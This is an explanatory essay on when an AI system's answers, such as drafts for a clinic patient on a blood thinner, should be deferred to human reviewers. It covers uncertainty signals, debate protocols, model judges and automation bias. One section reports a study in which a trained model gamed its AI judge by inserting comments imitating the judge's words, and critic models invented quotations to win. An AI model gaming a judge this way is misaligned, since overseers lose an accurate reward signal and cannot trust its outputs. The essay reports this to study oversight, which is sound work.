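A system that samples several candidate answers before choosing one produces signals that could trigger deferral to a person. These signals might reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls uncertainty "aleatoric" if it comes from the input, as with an ambiguous phrase, and "epistemic" if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More training can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and the two kinds require help from different people.

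| Signal | Does it detect ambiguity? | Does it detect ignorance? |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes among samples | Sometimes, but can't distinguish it from ignorance | Sometimes, but not if the model repeats one wrong answer |
| Semantic entropy | Barely | Yes on clear questions, weakly on ambiguous ones |
| Stated confidence | Not reliably | Partly, and not at all on some tasks |
| Debaters who don't converge | Only if they name what divides them | Only if at least one holds to the right answer |

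A simple count of votes treats "Keep taking it" and "Don't stop" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that imply each other. If *pᵢ* is the share of samples in group *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Ten differently worded versions of "keep taking it" have an entropy of 0. A seven-to-three split between continuing and stopping gives 0.61, and an even split gives 0.69.

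*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) compared semantic entropy with actual errors. On clear questions, errors were few when entropy was low and many when it was high, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was much the same at either level. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that current uncertainty measures are close to random on ambiguous questions.

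Semantic entropy doesn't reliably reveal ambiguity either. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, semantic entropy from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.54 at picking out the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. On a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, it scored 0.50. One likely reason is that all ten samples may assume that "blood thinner" means an anticoagulant, so entropy stays low even when the person means a different drug.

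A model's internal activity contains more information than its answers do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues got scores of 0.71 and 0.73 on AmbigQA from the Llama model's internal values. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Mind the Ambiguity*, 2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using a model's internal state before it began to answer. When a question gets a high ambiguity score, the system asks the user to clarify. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.48% across four open models.

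The classifier may have learned to recognise the rewriting model's style as well as ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that compared original questions with clarified versions. Real patients are vague in their own ways, so the clinic would have to test such a classifier on patients' messages before relying on it.

Stated confidence is easy to collect, but if a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, its confidence doesn't help a person choose which ones to check, even if the model is well calibrated. The usual methods of rescaling the scores don't help, because they leave the order the same. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Claude Sonnet scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.68. When Xu,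 Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked GPT-5-mini to detect deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Disagreement between debaters is informative only if they can concede, because debaters with assigned sides disagree on every question. In Jiang and colleagues' mediated exchanges, the models could change their answers, but they nearly always agreed, often on a wrong answer. A clinic that referred only the unresolved exchanges to a person would have missed those errors.

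### How Google DeepMind divided the work

The DeepMind study used disagreement among a model's repeated ratings to decide which sentences a person should see. The model rated each sentence 50 times, each time breaking it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim. The most common rating became its answer, and the share of usable samples that agreed became its confidence. People recruited online rated the same sentences without help, with an average of about 5.5 people per sentence, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

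| Sentences | Number | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 (calculated from the other rows) | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| Confidence of 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its votes were most divided. Using their verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the model alone (*p* = 0.012). If a wrong rating costs 10,000 and a review costs 50, as in the clinic's example, deferring one of the 280 sentences would prevent an expected loss of 10.8% × 10,000 = 1,080. A clinic with a single reviewer should expect somewhat less, because the majority verdict was more accurate than individual raters were. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same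 sentences they used to measure the gain, so they probably overestimated it a little.

The researchers then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it had passed to them. Separate groups of about 72 people each saw one of nine selections of the model's output, or none. A group over-relied on the model if it did worse than the unaided group on sentences the model had got wrong.

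| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No harm detected (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Search results only | No clear change | No harm detected |
| The overall verdict only | Better | Worse, but possibly by chance |
| The verdict and its confidence | Better | Over-reliance |
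| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts, with or without confidence | Better (84–86%) | Over-reliance |
| Two full outputs for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No harm detected |

Raters relied most on the model when they saw both its reasoning and its verdicts. This material helped them most when it was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than unaided raters. The quoted evidence gave them something to check without suggesting a conclusion. The pair of opposing outputs was in effect a one-round debate. It was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and many raters may have ignored it.

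Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the deferred sentences (*p* = 0.023). Nine kinds were tested, so even if none of them worked, there was about a one in five chance that at least one would reach that level of significance. In another round with more raters, majority verdicts based on the evidence were correct on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

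Some of that rise may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that combining their verdicts with the model's gave 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A pharmacist who reviews drafts every day is probably more like these practised raters than the beginners, so a clinic should be cautious about showing her the model's verdict.

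### Why confidence often sends the wrong cases

Later studies tried this kind of division on other tasks, with less success. Xu and colleagues used 1,586 items covering science, long texts, factual search and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from untrained people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending low-confidence items to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

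GPT-5-mini was right on only 37.7% of the items where it was least confident, but unaided people were right on only 28.4% of them, so deferring them all to people would have added errors. In the DeepMind study, the model also struggled with the sentences it deferred, but people found them easier. Low confidence can show that a question is hard for the model, but whether to defer it also depends on how hard it is for the person.

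Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models were more evenly matched. Across 3,957 items, Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the majority of three people on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true of 15.5%. A router that always chose the correct side when only one was right would therefore reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. People were right in 45% of the cases where exactly one side was right, so a router improves on Sonnet alone only if that share is above half among the items it sends to people.

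None of the tested routers consistently did better than whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the model. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment and pairing of people with a model, and picked the best routing method for each after seeing the test results. Even so, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Some combinations did help, but a clinic would have to test its people and model on the same cases to find out whether theirs was one of them.

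The raters in all three studies were members of the public. A specialist pharmacist should do better on drug interactions, so the deferral rule would send her more cases. The routing problem would remain, because her advantage over the model may not be greatest where the model is least confident.

### Tie-breaker, checker or holder of a veto

Once a case reaches a person, her role determines which errors she can correct.

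| Role | What she can do | Errors she can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | Choose among the candidates when they split | A wrong answer on which all the samples agree, or a question with no right candidate |
| Checker of the winner | Approve, change or reject the selected answer | A plausible mistake that she doesn't notice |
| Holder of a veto | Block the selected answer | The same, and she can't supply a better answer |

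People who are shown several candidate answers can still miss the right one. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidates in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lie detection and 16% on a test about emotions in conversation. They couldn't see which candidate the model ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The top-ranked answers may have come with more convincing rationales.

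People who saw candidates also made mistakes more like the model's. Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while groups that saw candidates were right on 20.6%. On the items that Sonnet got right, groups that saw candidates did 7.3 points better than unaided groups. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But a tie-breaker is useful only if she corrects the model's errors, and seeing its candidates apparently made that less likely. A clinic could ask for her own answer before showing her the candidates.

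A person who checks a model's answer, like the DeepMind raters who saw a full output, may rely on it too much. She may also change a right answer to a wrong one, as some physicians in the g-AMIE study made diagnoses worse by editing them.

She can veto a draft without knowing the right answer. Suppose that holding back a draft and telephoning the man costs 300, and that the call prevents the error if there was one. She should block any draft she thinks has more than a 3% chance of being wrong, since 3% of 10,000 is 300. Suppose also that 4% of drafts are wrong, and that she blocks half of those and a tenth of the correct ones. On average she prevents a loss of 200 per draft. She blocks 11.6% of drafts, which costs about 35 per draft, and her time costs another 50, so the clinic gains about 115 per draft.

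In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans on a test of AI agents' actions, while groups that saw candidate answers recognised 81.2%. A person with a veto may therefore use it better if she reads the draft before seeing any model's opinion of it.

### Confident errors that models share

Any rule that sends answers to a person only when the model seems unsure will miss the errors the model makes confidently. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model's samples disagreed on 20 of those and were unanimous on the other 20. If the clinic defers only the answers where samples disagreed, 20 wrong answers still go out, even if the pharmacist corrects every error she sees.

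One possible remedy is to consult other models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the variation among one model's samples, which detects errors better than that variation alone. The combined measure can still underestimate the uncertainty if the models have similar training data or designs and therefore all recommend the miconazole gel.

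In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often models share their most confident errors. They studied two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict on a text and write no explanation. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings, or 84 per model, and had three ordinary language models judge the same items.

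| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Some of these errors may be defensible judgements. In the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed about the label for 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Models that shared a reasonable reading that differed from the label would also appear to share a mistake. But the language models repeated some of Jev's errors even where the raters were unanimous, so disputed labels can't explain all the shared errors.

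Shared errors limit how accurate a cascade can be. In a cascade, a cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge only when the cheap judge keeps correct verdicts that the expensive one would have got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found few such verdicts when Jev went first. With low-priced language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold that worked best on the test data. On medical replies from HealthBench, the largest gain was 2.0 points, which could be chance. Most of the cascades still saved money.

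The second-stage judges were all models, and a person may be a better choice. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. A person can correct a confident error only if she sees it, but showing her every confident answer could do more harm than good. On the sentences that DeepMind's model kept, its error rate was about 8% and the raters' was about 18%.

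A clinic can instead defer questions by subject. It could send the pharmacist every question that mentions warfarin and another medicine, however confident the model is. She would then see the question about the gel. Shi and colleagues found that a router using the question's content caught more of the cases where people were right and the model was wrong than a router using split votes. It also replaced more of the model's right answers, so the clinic should choose subjects on which it knows its reviewers do better than the model.

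For the remaining confident answers, the clinic can review a random sample. An error costs 10,000 and a review costs 50, so reviewing all of these answers would be justified if more than 0.5% were wrong, provided the pharmacist recognises every error. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, she would have to check about 600 random answers and find no errors.

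## What human judgement costs and when a model can stand in

If a review costs $50, checking those 600 random answers costs $30,000. The reviewer's wage is only part of that price. The full cost of a human judgement on one question is

*C* = *k* × [(*w* × *t* + *b*) / (1 − *r*) + *T* / *m*] + *D*.

Here *k* is the number of judges, *w* their hourly wage, *t* the hours each spends on the question, *b* the average bonus and *r* the share of verdicts that are unusable. *T* is the cost of training one judge, who then answers *m* questions, and *D* is the harm that waiting does to the person who asked.

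### The price of a verdict

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues gives real figures for most of these terms. They paid each participant $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus a $0.50 bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. They planned for five people to judge each slanted debate, so five verdicts on one question would cost 5 × $4.50 = $22.50 before bonuses.

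Bonuses and exclusions raise that price. Roughly 52% of participants chose correctly, so the average bonus was about $0.26. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 submissions because the participant had failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. If they paid everyone, including the people they excluded, a usable verdict cost (4.50 + 0.26) / 0.9225 = $5.16, and five cost $25.80. Both exclusion rules screened for attention. Excluding people for wrong verdicts would have made the remaining judges look better than they were.

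The 15 minutes also included instructions, a practice round with feedback and a closing questionnaire. Each person received the instructions and practice to judge just one debate. A clinic that keeps the same reviewers for months can use the same training for hundreds of answers.

These verdicts were cheap but barely more accurate than chance. The next table shows how many judges it takes for the majority to be right about 95% of the time on a two-choice question, if their errors are independent.

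| Each judge's accuracy | Judges needed | Cost at $5.16 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | $36 |
| 70% | 15 | $77 |
| 60% | about 65 | about $335 |
| 52% | about 1,700 | about $8,800 |

More skilled judges charge more. Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct, fully confident verdict, so a student programmer who took all ten minutes to give one earned $54 an hour, and five such verdicts cost $45. Suppose a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes fifteen minutes per verdict. One verdict then costs $37.50, and five cost $187.50. If 5% of her reviews are unusable, and the cost of four hours of training is spread over only 60 answers, the cost of one review rises to 37.50 / 0.95 + 600 / 60 = $49.47, close to the $50 in the clinic's example.

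At these prices, seven doctors who are each right 80% of the time cost $346, about as much as 65 members of the public who are each right 60% of the time. One doctor who is right 95% of the time is about as accurate as either group and costs $50. Hiring lower-paid judges saves money only if they are accurate enough that the clinic doesn't need dozens of them.

Delay can be the biggest drawback of human review. If the 78-year-old keeps taking his anticoagulant as usual, a day's wait probably matters little, unless he hit his head when he fell. Queues also make the wait hard to predict. If a doctor can review 24 answers a day but receives 26, 40 will be waiting after 20 working days, and a new one will then wait more than a day and a half.

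### How little of a debate a judge has to read

One way to reduce the human effort is to give the judge less to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define Debate Query Complexity for debates about yes-or-no questions as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The count includes bits the judge inspects in both the question's input and the debate transcript, but not the rest of what the debaters write.

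The saving comes from a procedure called cross-examination, which works like this for a question that a computer could answer:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down the result of every step. Each step is a logic gate, which combines two earlier values by a rule such as AND.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
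3. The judge looks up Alice's result for that gate and the two inputs, and checks that one step.

If Alice has written that 1 AND 0 makes 1, she loses. It takes log₂(*s*) bits to give the number of one gate out of *s*, and the judge then reads three values, so

Debate Query Complexity ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3.

For about a million steps, or 2²⁰, the limit is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the number of steps raises the limit by only one bit.

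No procedure can go much lower when every bit of the input can affect the answer. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on what she has read so far, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible inputs. With a million input bits, she therefore needs about 20 readings, because otherwise she would never read some bit that could change the answer. Letting her choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

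Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. Their theorem gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because the number depends on the size of the circuit needed to apply the rules of the original debate. If that circuit has a trillion gates, the limit is about 43 bits, which is still very few.

However, the number of bits does not measure how much time a person needs. Twenty of the 23 bits only spell out a gate's number, which a person can read at a glance. The other three are trivial to check in a logic circuit, but the equivalent step in a medical argument might be deciding whether the Swiss study of recurrent fallers adjusted properly for other illnesses. If a doctor needs an hour to answer yes or no, her answer counts as one bit but costs $150. She may also have to read much of the surrounding argument to understand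 the step.

The bound assumes that the judge never misreads anything. If she has a 1% chance of getting each of the 23 readings wrong, she has only a 79% chance (0.99²³) of getting them all right. Reading everything three times and taking the majority would raise this to about 99.3% but require 69 readings. Rereading corrects slips but not misconceptions, so a judge with a misconception remains open to judge hacking however often she rereads.

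Debate Query Complexity is defined only for questions with a fixed answer for every input. The man's question about his blood thinner can't be written as a circuit, because part of the answer depends on what he fears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of readings would change for questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models need as few readings as the theory predicts. Their theory also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate.

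### Checking one sub-claim at random

A real Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol in which he doesn't have to. Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice states that 66 meet both conditions. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one.

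Had Alice stated that only 50 of the 99 papers supported her, a single false statement could be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance would be only 2%. The protocol therefore penalises arguments that depend so heavily on each piece of evidence:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, has to lead from those answers to her claim, or she loses.
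2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the one sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if that judgement matches her answer.

The measure in step 2 is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives every sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. With 66 supporting papers, an overturning set must include at least 17 of them, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

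Bob then draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form an overturning set, so they weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. He draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and at least ρ⁻ᵈ over all *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times gives a 95% chance of catching a false claim at least once. Each run needs one human judgement, so at $50 per judgement the total is $9,550. Judging every sub-claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements and cost about $48.5 million.

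Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that only asks people for verdicts can do much better. For an argument with this sensitivity and depth, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 judgements. Their guarantee covers each individual question, which matters to a patient who asks only one, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions.

A human judge's errors matter more here than in a single debate. If she wrongly rejects 2% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 191 runs about 98% of the time. The clinic could have four more judges check every rejection and go by the majority. If the judges' mistakes are independent, this cuts that chance to under 2%. It adds only about 16 judgements, because the first judge would reject about four of the 191 true sub-claims.

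The sum also holds only if Alice knows whether her sub-claims are true. Under the theorem, she may consult human judgement too, and if she needed one verdict for each of 99 sub-claims at three levels, a single run could require another 297 verdicts. Li and colleagues did not test the protocol on models or people. Medical evidence can seldom be combined by majority vote, because one large trial can outweigh twenty small studies, so people would first have to agree on a better rule.

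### Correcting a model's labels with a small human sample

A clinic that wants to know how many of its answers are unsafe doesn't need a debate about each one. It can have a model judge label all of them and use a pharmacist's labels on a random sample to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to do this without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. With human labels *Y* on *n* answers, and model labels *f* on those and on *N* others, the estimate is

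average of *f* over the *N* answers + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* answers.

The second part measures how far the model is off on average and removes that error from the first part.

In a hypothetical example, a model judge labels 8% of 10,000 answers unsafe. A pharmacist and the model both label another 400 randomly chosen answers.

| | Pharmacist says unsafe | Pharmacist says safe |
|---|---|---|
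| Model says unsafe | 28 | 6 |
| Model says safe | 20 | 346 |

The pharmacist calls 48 of the 400 unsafe (12%) and the model calls 34 unsafe (8.5%), so the model's rate is 3.5 points too low. The corrected estimate is 8 + 3.5 = 11.5%. Its 95% confidence interval is

11.5% ± 1.96 × √(σ²₁ / *n* + σ²₂ / *N*),

where σ²₁ is the variance of the differences between the two sets of labels and σ²₂ is the variance of the model's labels. Here they are 0.0638 and 0.0736, which gives a margin of 2.5 points.

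| Labels used | Unsafe answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 8.0% | ±0.5 |
| Pharmacist only | 12.0% | ±3.2 |
| Both | 11.5% | ±2.5 |
| Both, with a tuned weight | 11.6% | ±2.4 |

Using the model's labels alone gives the narrowest margin of error but the least accurate estimate, because a larger sample doesn't correct for the unsafe drafts the model misses.

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023). If the model is inaccurate, the original method can produce a wider interval than the human labels alone would. The refinement multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, which is 0 if those labels are useless. The original method is equivalent to setting λ to 1. In this example the best weight is about 0.74.

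In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) find that when model labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and model scores. They derive this rule for comparisons between two systems, where the relevant scores are the differences between the systems' outputs, and check the approach on six sets of machine translations. In the clinic's example, the squared correlation is 0.44, but the saving is slightly lower, at 42%, because the number of model labels is limited. Without the model, the pharmacist would need 688 reviews instead of 400 for the same margin, which would cost another $14,400 at $50 each.

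A moderately good model saves only a modest share of the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. The formulas for the interval also become unreliable when the human sample is small or the error in question is very rare. If only two of the 400 answers could have killed somebody, the clinic shouldn't put much trust in a margin calculated from them.

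The method treats human labels as the gold standard, so it can't detect a bias in them. Suppose that 14.6% of the clinic's answers are actually unsafe, but the pharmacist passes a fifth of those because of her mistaken belief about the mouth gel. Her labels then put the rate near 12%. With the tuned weight, the interval runs from 9.2% to 14.0% and excludes the true rate. Her labels alone give an interval of 8.8% to 15.2%, which includes the true rate only because it is wider. More model labels would narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the model makes the same mistake, its labels will agree with hers more often, and the method will report a larger saving.

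Persuasion can cause the same problem. If all the human labels came from people who had read slanted arguments like those in the detective-story study, no number of model labels would reveal that the arguments had shifted their judgement.

Two other limits matter in a clinic. The sample has to be random, so the pharmacist can't reuse her reviews of answers that the system flagged as doubtful. The correction also applies only to the overall rate, so it can show that the model misses unsafe answers, but not whether the answer on the 78-year-old's screen is one of them.

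### Replacing the judge with models

Model judges cost so little that a clinic could use several and take a vote. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, could judge whether answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. Each setting covered 64,824 judgements. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges, and the best jury was right 89.61% of the time.

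That gain amounts to about 39 judgements out of 64,824, for three times the computation. It could easily be chance, especially since this jury was the best of ten. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues explain the difference by shared errors. With *K* judges who each err at a rate ε, and an average correlation of ρ̄ between their errors, the variance of the jury's average error is

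ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ̄] / *K*.

When ρ̄ is 0, three judges cut the variance to a third. When it is 1, they don't reduce it at all.

Discussion among the models made the results worse. Three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every version of this setup scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below its strongest member working alone. A bare verdict of right or wrong gives the other judges little to examine, and a mistake made with confidence can spread.

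Even the 89.55% overstates how well these models could stand in for a pharmacist. They were given the reference answer to every question and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. A clinic has no reference answer for a new patient, and Laddha and colleagues didn't test medical or legal reasoning. Being good at one kind of judging also didn't guarantee being good at another. The model that was best at judging whether answers were correct came ninth at scoring conversations, where the standard was larger models' scores. Its ratings of article summaries had a rank correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings. If the Pearson correlation was similar, using its ratings would save roughly a quarter of the human ratings needed in a study of average summary quality.

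A model judge can also become less reliable as the model being trained learns what the judge rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a model's ratings instead of people's. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. No person judged any of the solutions. In the debate version, copies of the trained model also acted as critics, which argued that a solution was wrong and received more reward when the judge agreed. In both versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

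| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
| Model judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the model judge and the answer key, but its larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak for much longer. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising later in training while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's words, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. A clinic without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so that stability would matter more to it than the two extra points.

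The critics also exploited the judge. In early trials they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, until the researchers set a word limit. The final limits, of up to 150 words, can also cut off a sound but complicated objection. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, critics invented quotations from the solutions. Giving the solver a turn to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

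The study covers only mathematics problems with definite answers, and the judge belonged to the same model family as the solver. A human judge might have performed better or worse, since debate affected people and models differently in some experiments.

A clinic that trained its system this way would still need people to check whether the answers had improved. A pharmacist could label 400 random answers before training and another 400 afterwards, and the clinic could use a model's labels to narrow both margins of error. With margins like those in the example, the clinic could detect a change of about 3.4 points. At $50 each, the 800 reviews would cost $40,000. The comparison would fail if the system had learned to write drafts that persuaded the pharmacist too, whether or not they were correct.

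## Human approval of AI answers in medicine and law

When the pharmacist approves the draft reply to the 78-year-old, the clinic treats it as safe to send. It assumes that a qualified person who read the answer would have stopped it if it were wrong. Hospitals, law firms and courts make the same argument, which holds only if the reviewer has time to check the answer, can recognise an error, is not swayed by the draft already on her screen, and has the authority to reject it.

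An error gets through if any one of these fails, so the chance of stopping it is a product:

A doctor or lawyer who reviews a wrong AI answer will stop it only if she checks it, sees the error, trusts her own view, and is able to reject the answer. The probability that she stops it is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

With invented values of 90%, 70%, 80% and 95%, the result is 48%. If 4% of drafts are wrong, as in the clinic's example, about 2% of all drafts would still go out wrong with her approval, even if she never made a correct draft wrong.

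### Errors that a reviewer can see

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 children in a children's emergency department. Each child was assigned either a discharge document that staff assembled from standard templates or one that a language model drafted and a doctor edited and signed. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

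| Fault in the AI drafts | Number | Doctors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the draft includes a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it replaces a real entry with something equally plausible. For example, "PE" in an old record can mean pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). If the draft for the man on the blood thinner mentions "your lung clot in 2019", the pharmacist may see it as another reason for him to stay on the drug.

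The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, yet 20 of the 44 faults in the table survived. A hospital that counted only edits would have overestimated how carefully they were reading. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the signed versions, which would show what reviewers miss as well as what they change. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true share of records with such a discrepancy could still be as high as 5%.

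Reviewers also need local knowledge to spot some errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses from a system for African clinics. The model once read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", a mistake a local clinician would see at once. The model also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A doctor who had only worked on the coast might well have agreed that the level was abnormal.

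Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. It found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, but 47% left out clinically relevant information. Newer models may omit less, but a reviewer still has to know what should be there. If the man's record mentions a blow to the head and the draft doesn't, the pharmacist can find every sentence correct and still approve a dangerous answer.

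Human review can still be useful. *For the record*, an overview of software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some speech-recognition mistakes are probably easy to notice because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well.

### Time to look

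An AI system can draft a note on a fifteen-minute consultation in about a minute. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 24 patients a day would spend an hour and 48 minutes editing. Clinics often buy these systems to save time, so they have an incentive to plan for less editing time than doctors would need.

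Claims that AI saves time are more common than measurements of the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians used the drafts less than expected and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, says, "That saved time has now been replaced with the time that's required to review." One of her patients had said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the software recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

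The output of an approved product still needs to be read closely. *The AI Scribe Illusion*, a Trust the Evidence commentary hostile to AI note-writing software, reports on an Ontario audit of 20 such systems that the province had approved. All 20 produced at least one significant inaccuracy in testing. Nine invented details, and 17 left out key information about mental health in at least one scenario.

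Google's g-AMIE saves physicians time by interviewing patients for them, and it withholds its advice until a physician has approved it. Vedadi and colleagues found that this oversight took less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier studies. They also compared g-AMIE with clinicians who interviewed patients under the same ban on giving advice, and the final decisions were better when g-AMIE had done the interviews. Clinicians don't normally work under that ban, so the comparison favours g-AMIE. It still suggests that a better draft can lead to a better decision after the same quick review. The physicians' edits seldom improved the diagnosis, so they don't explain the difference.

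### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, to research on aviation. Researchers later found the same tendency among doctors who used decision-support software.

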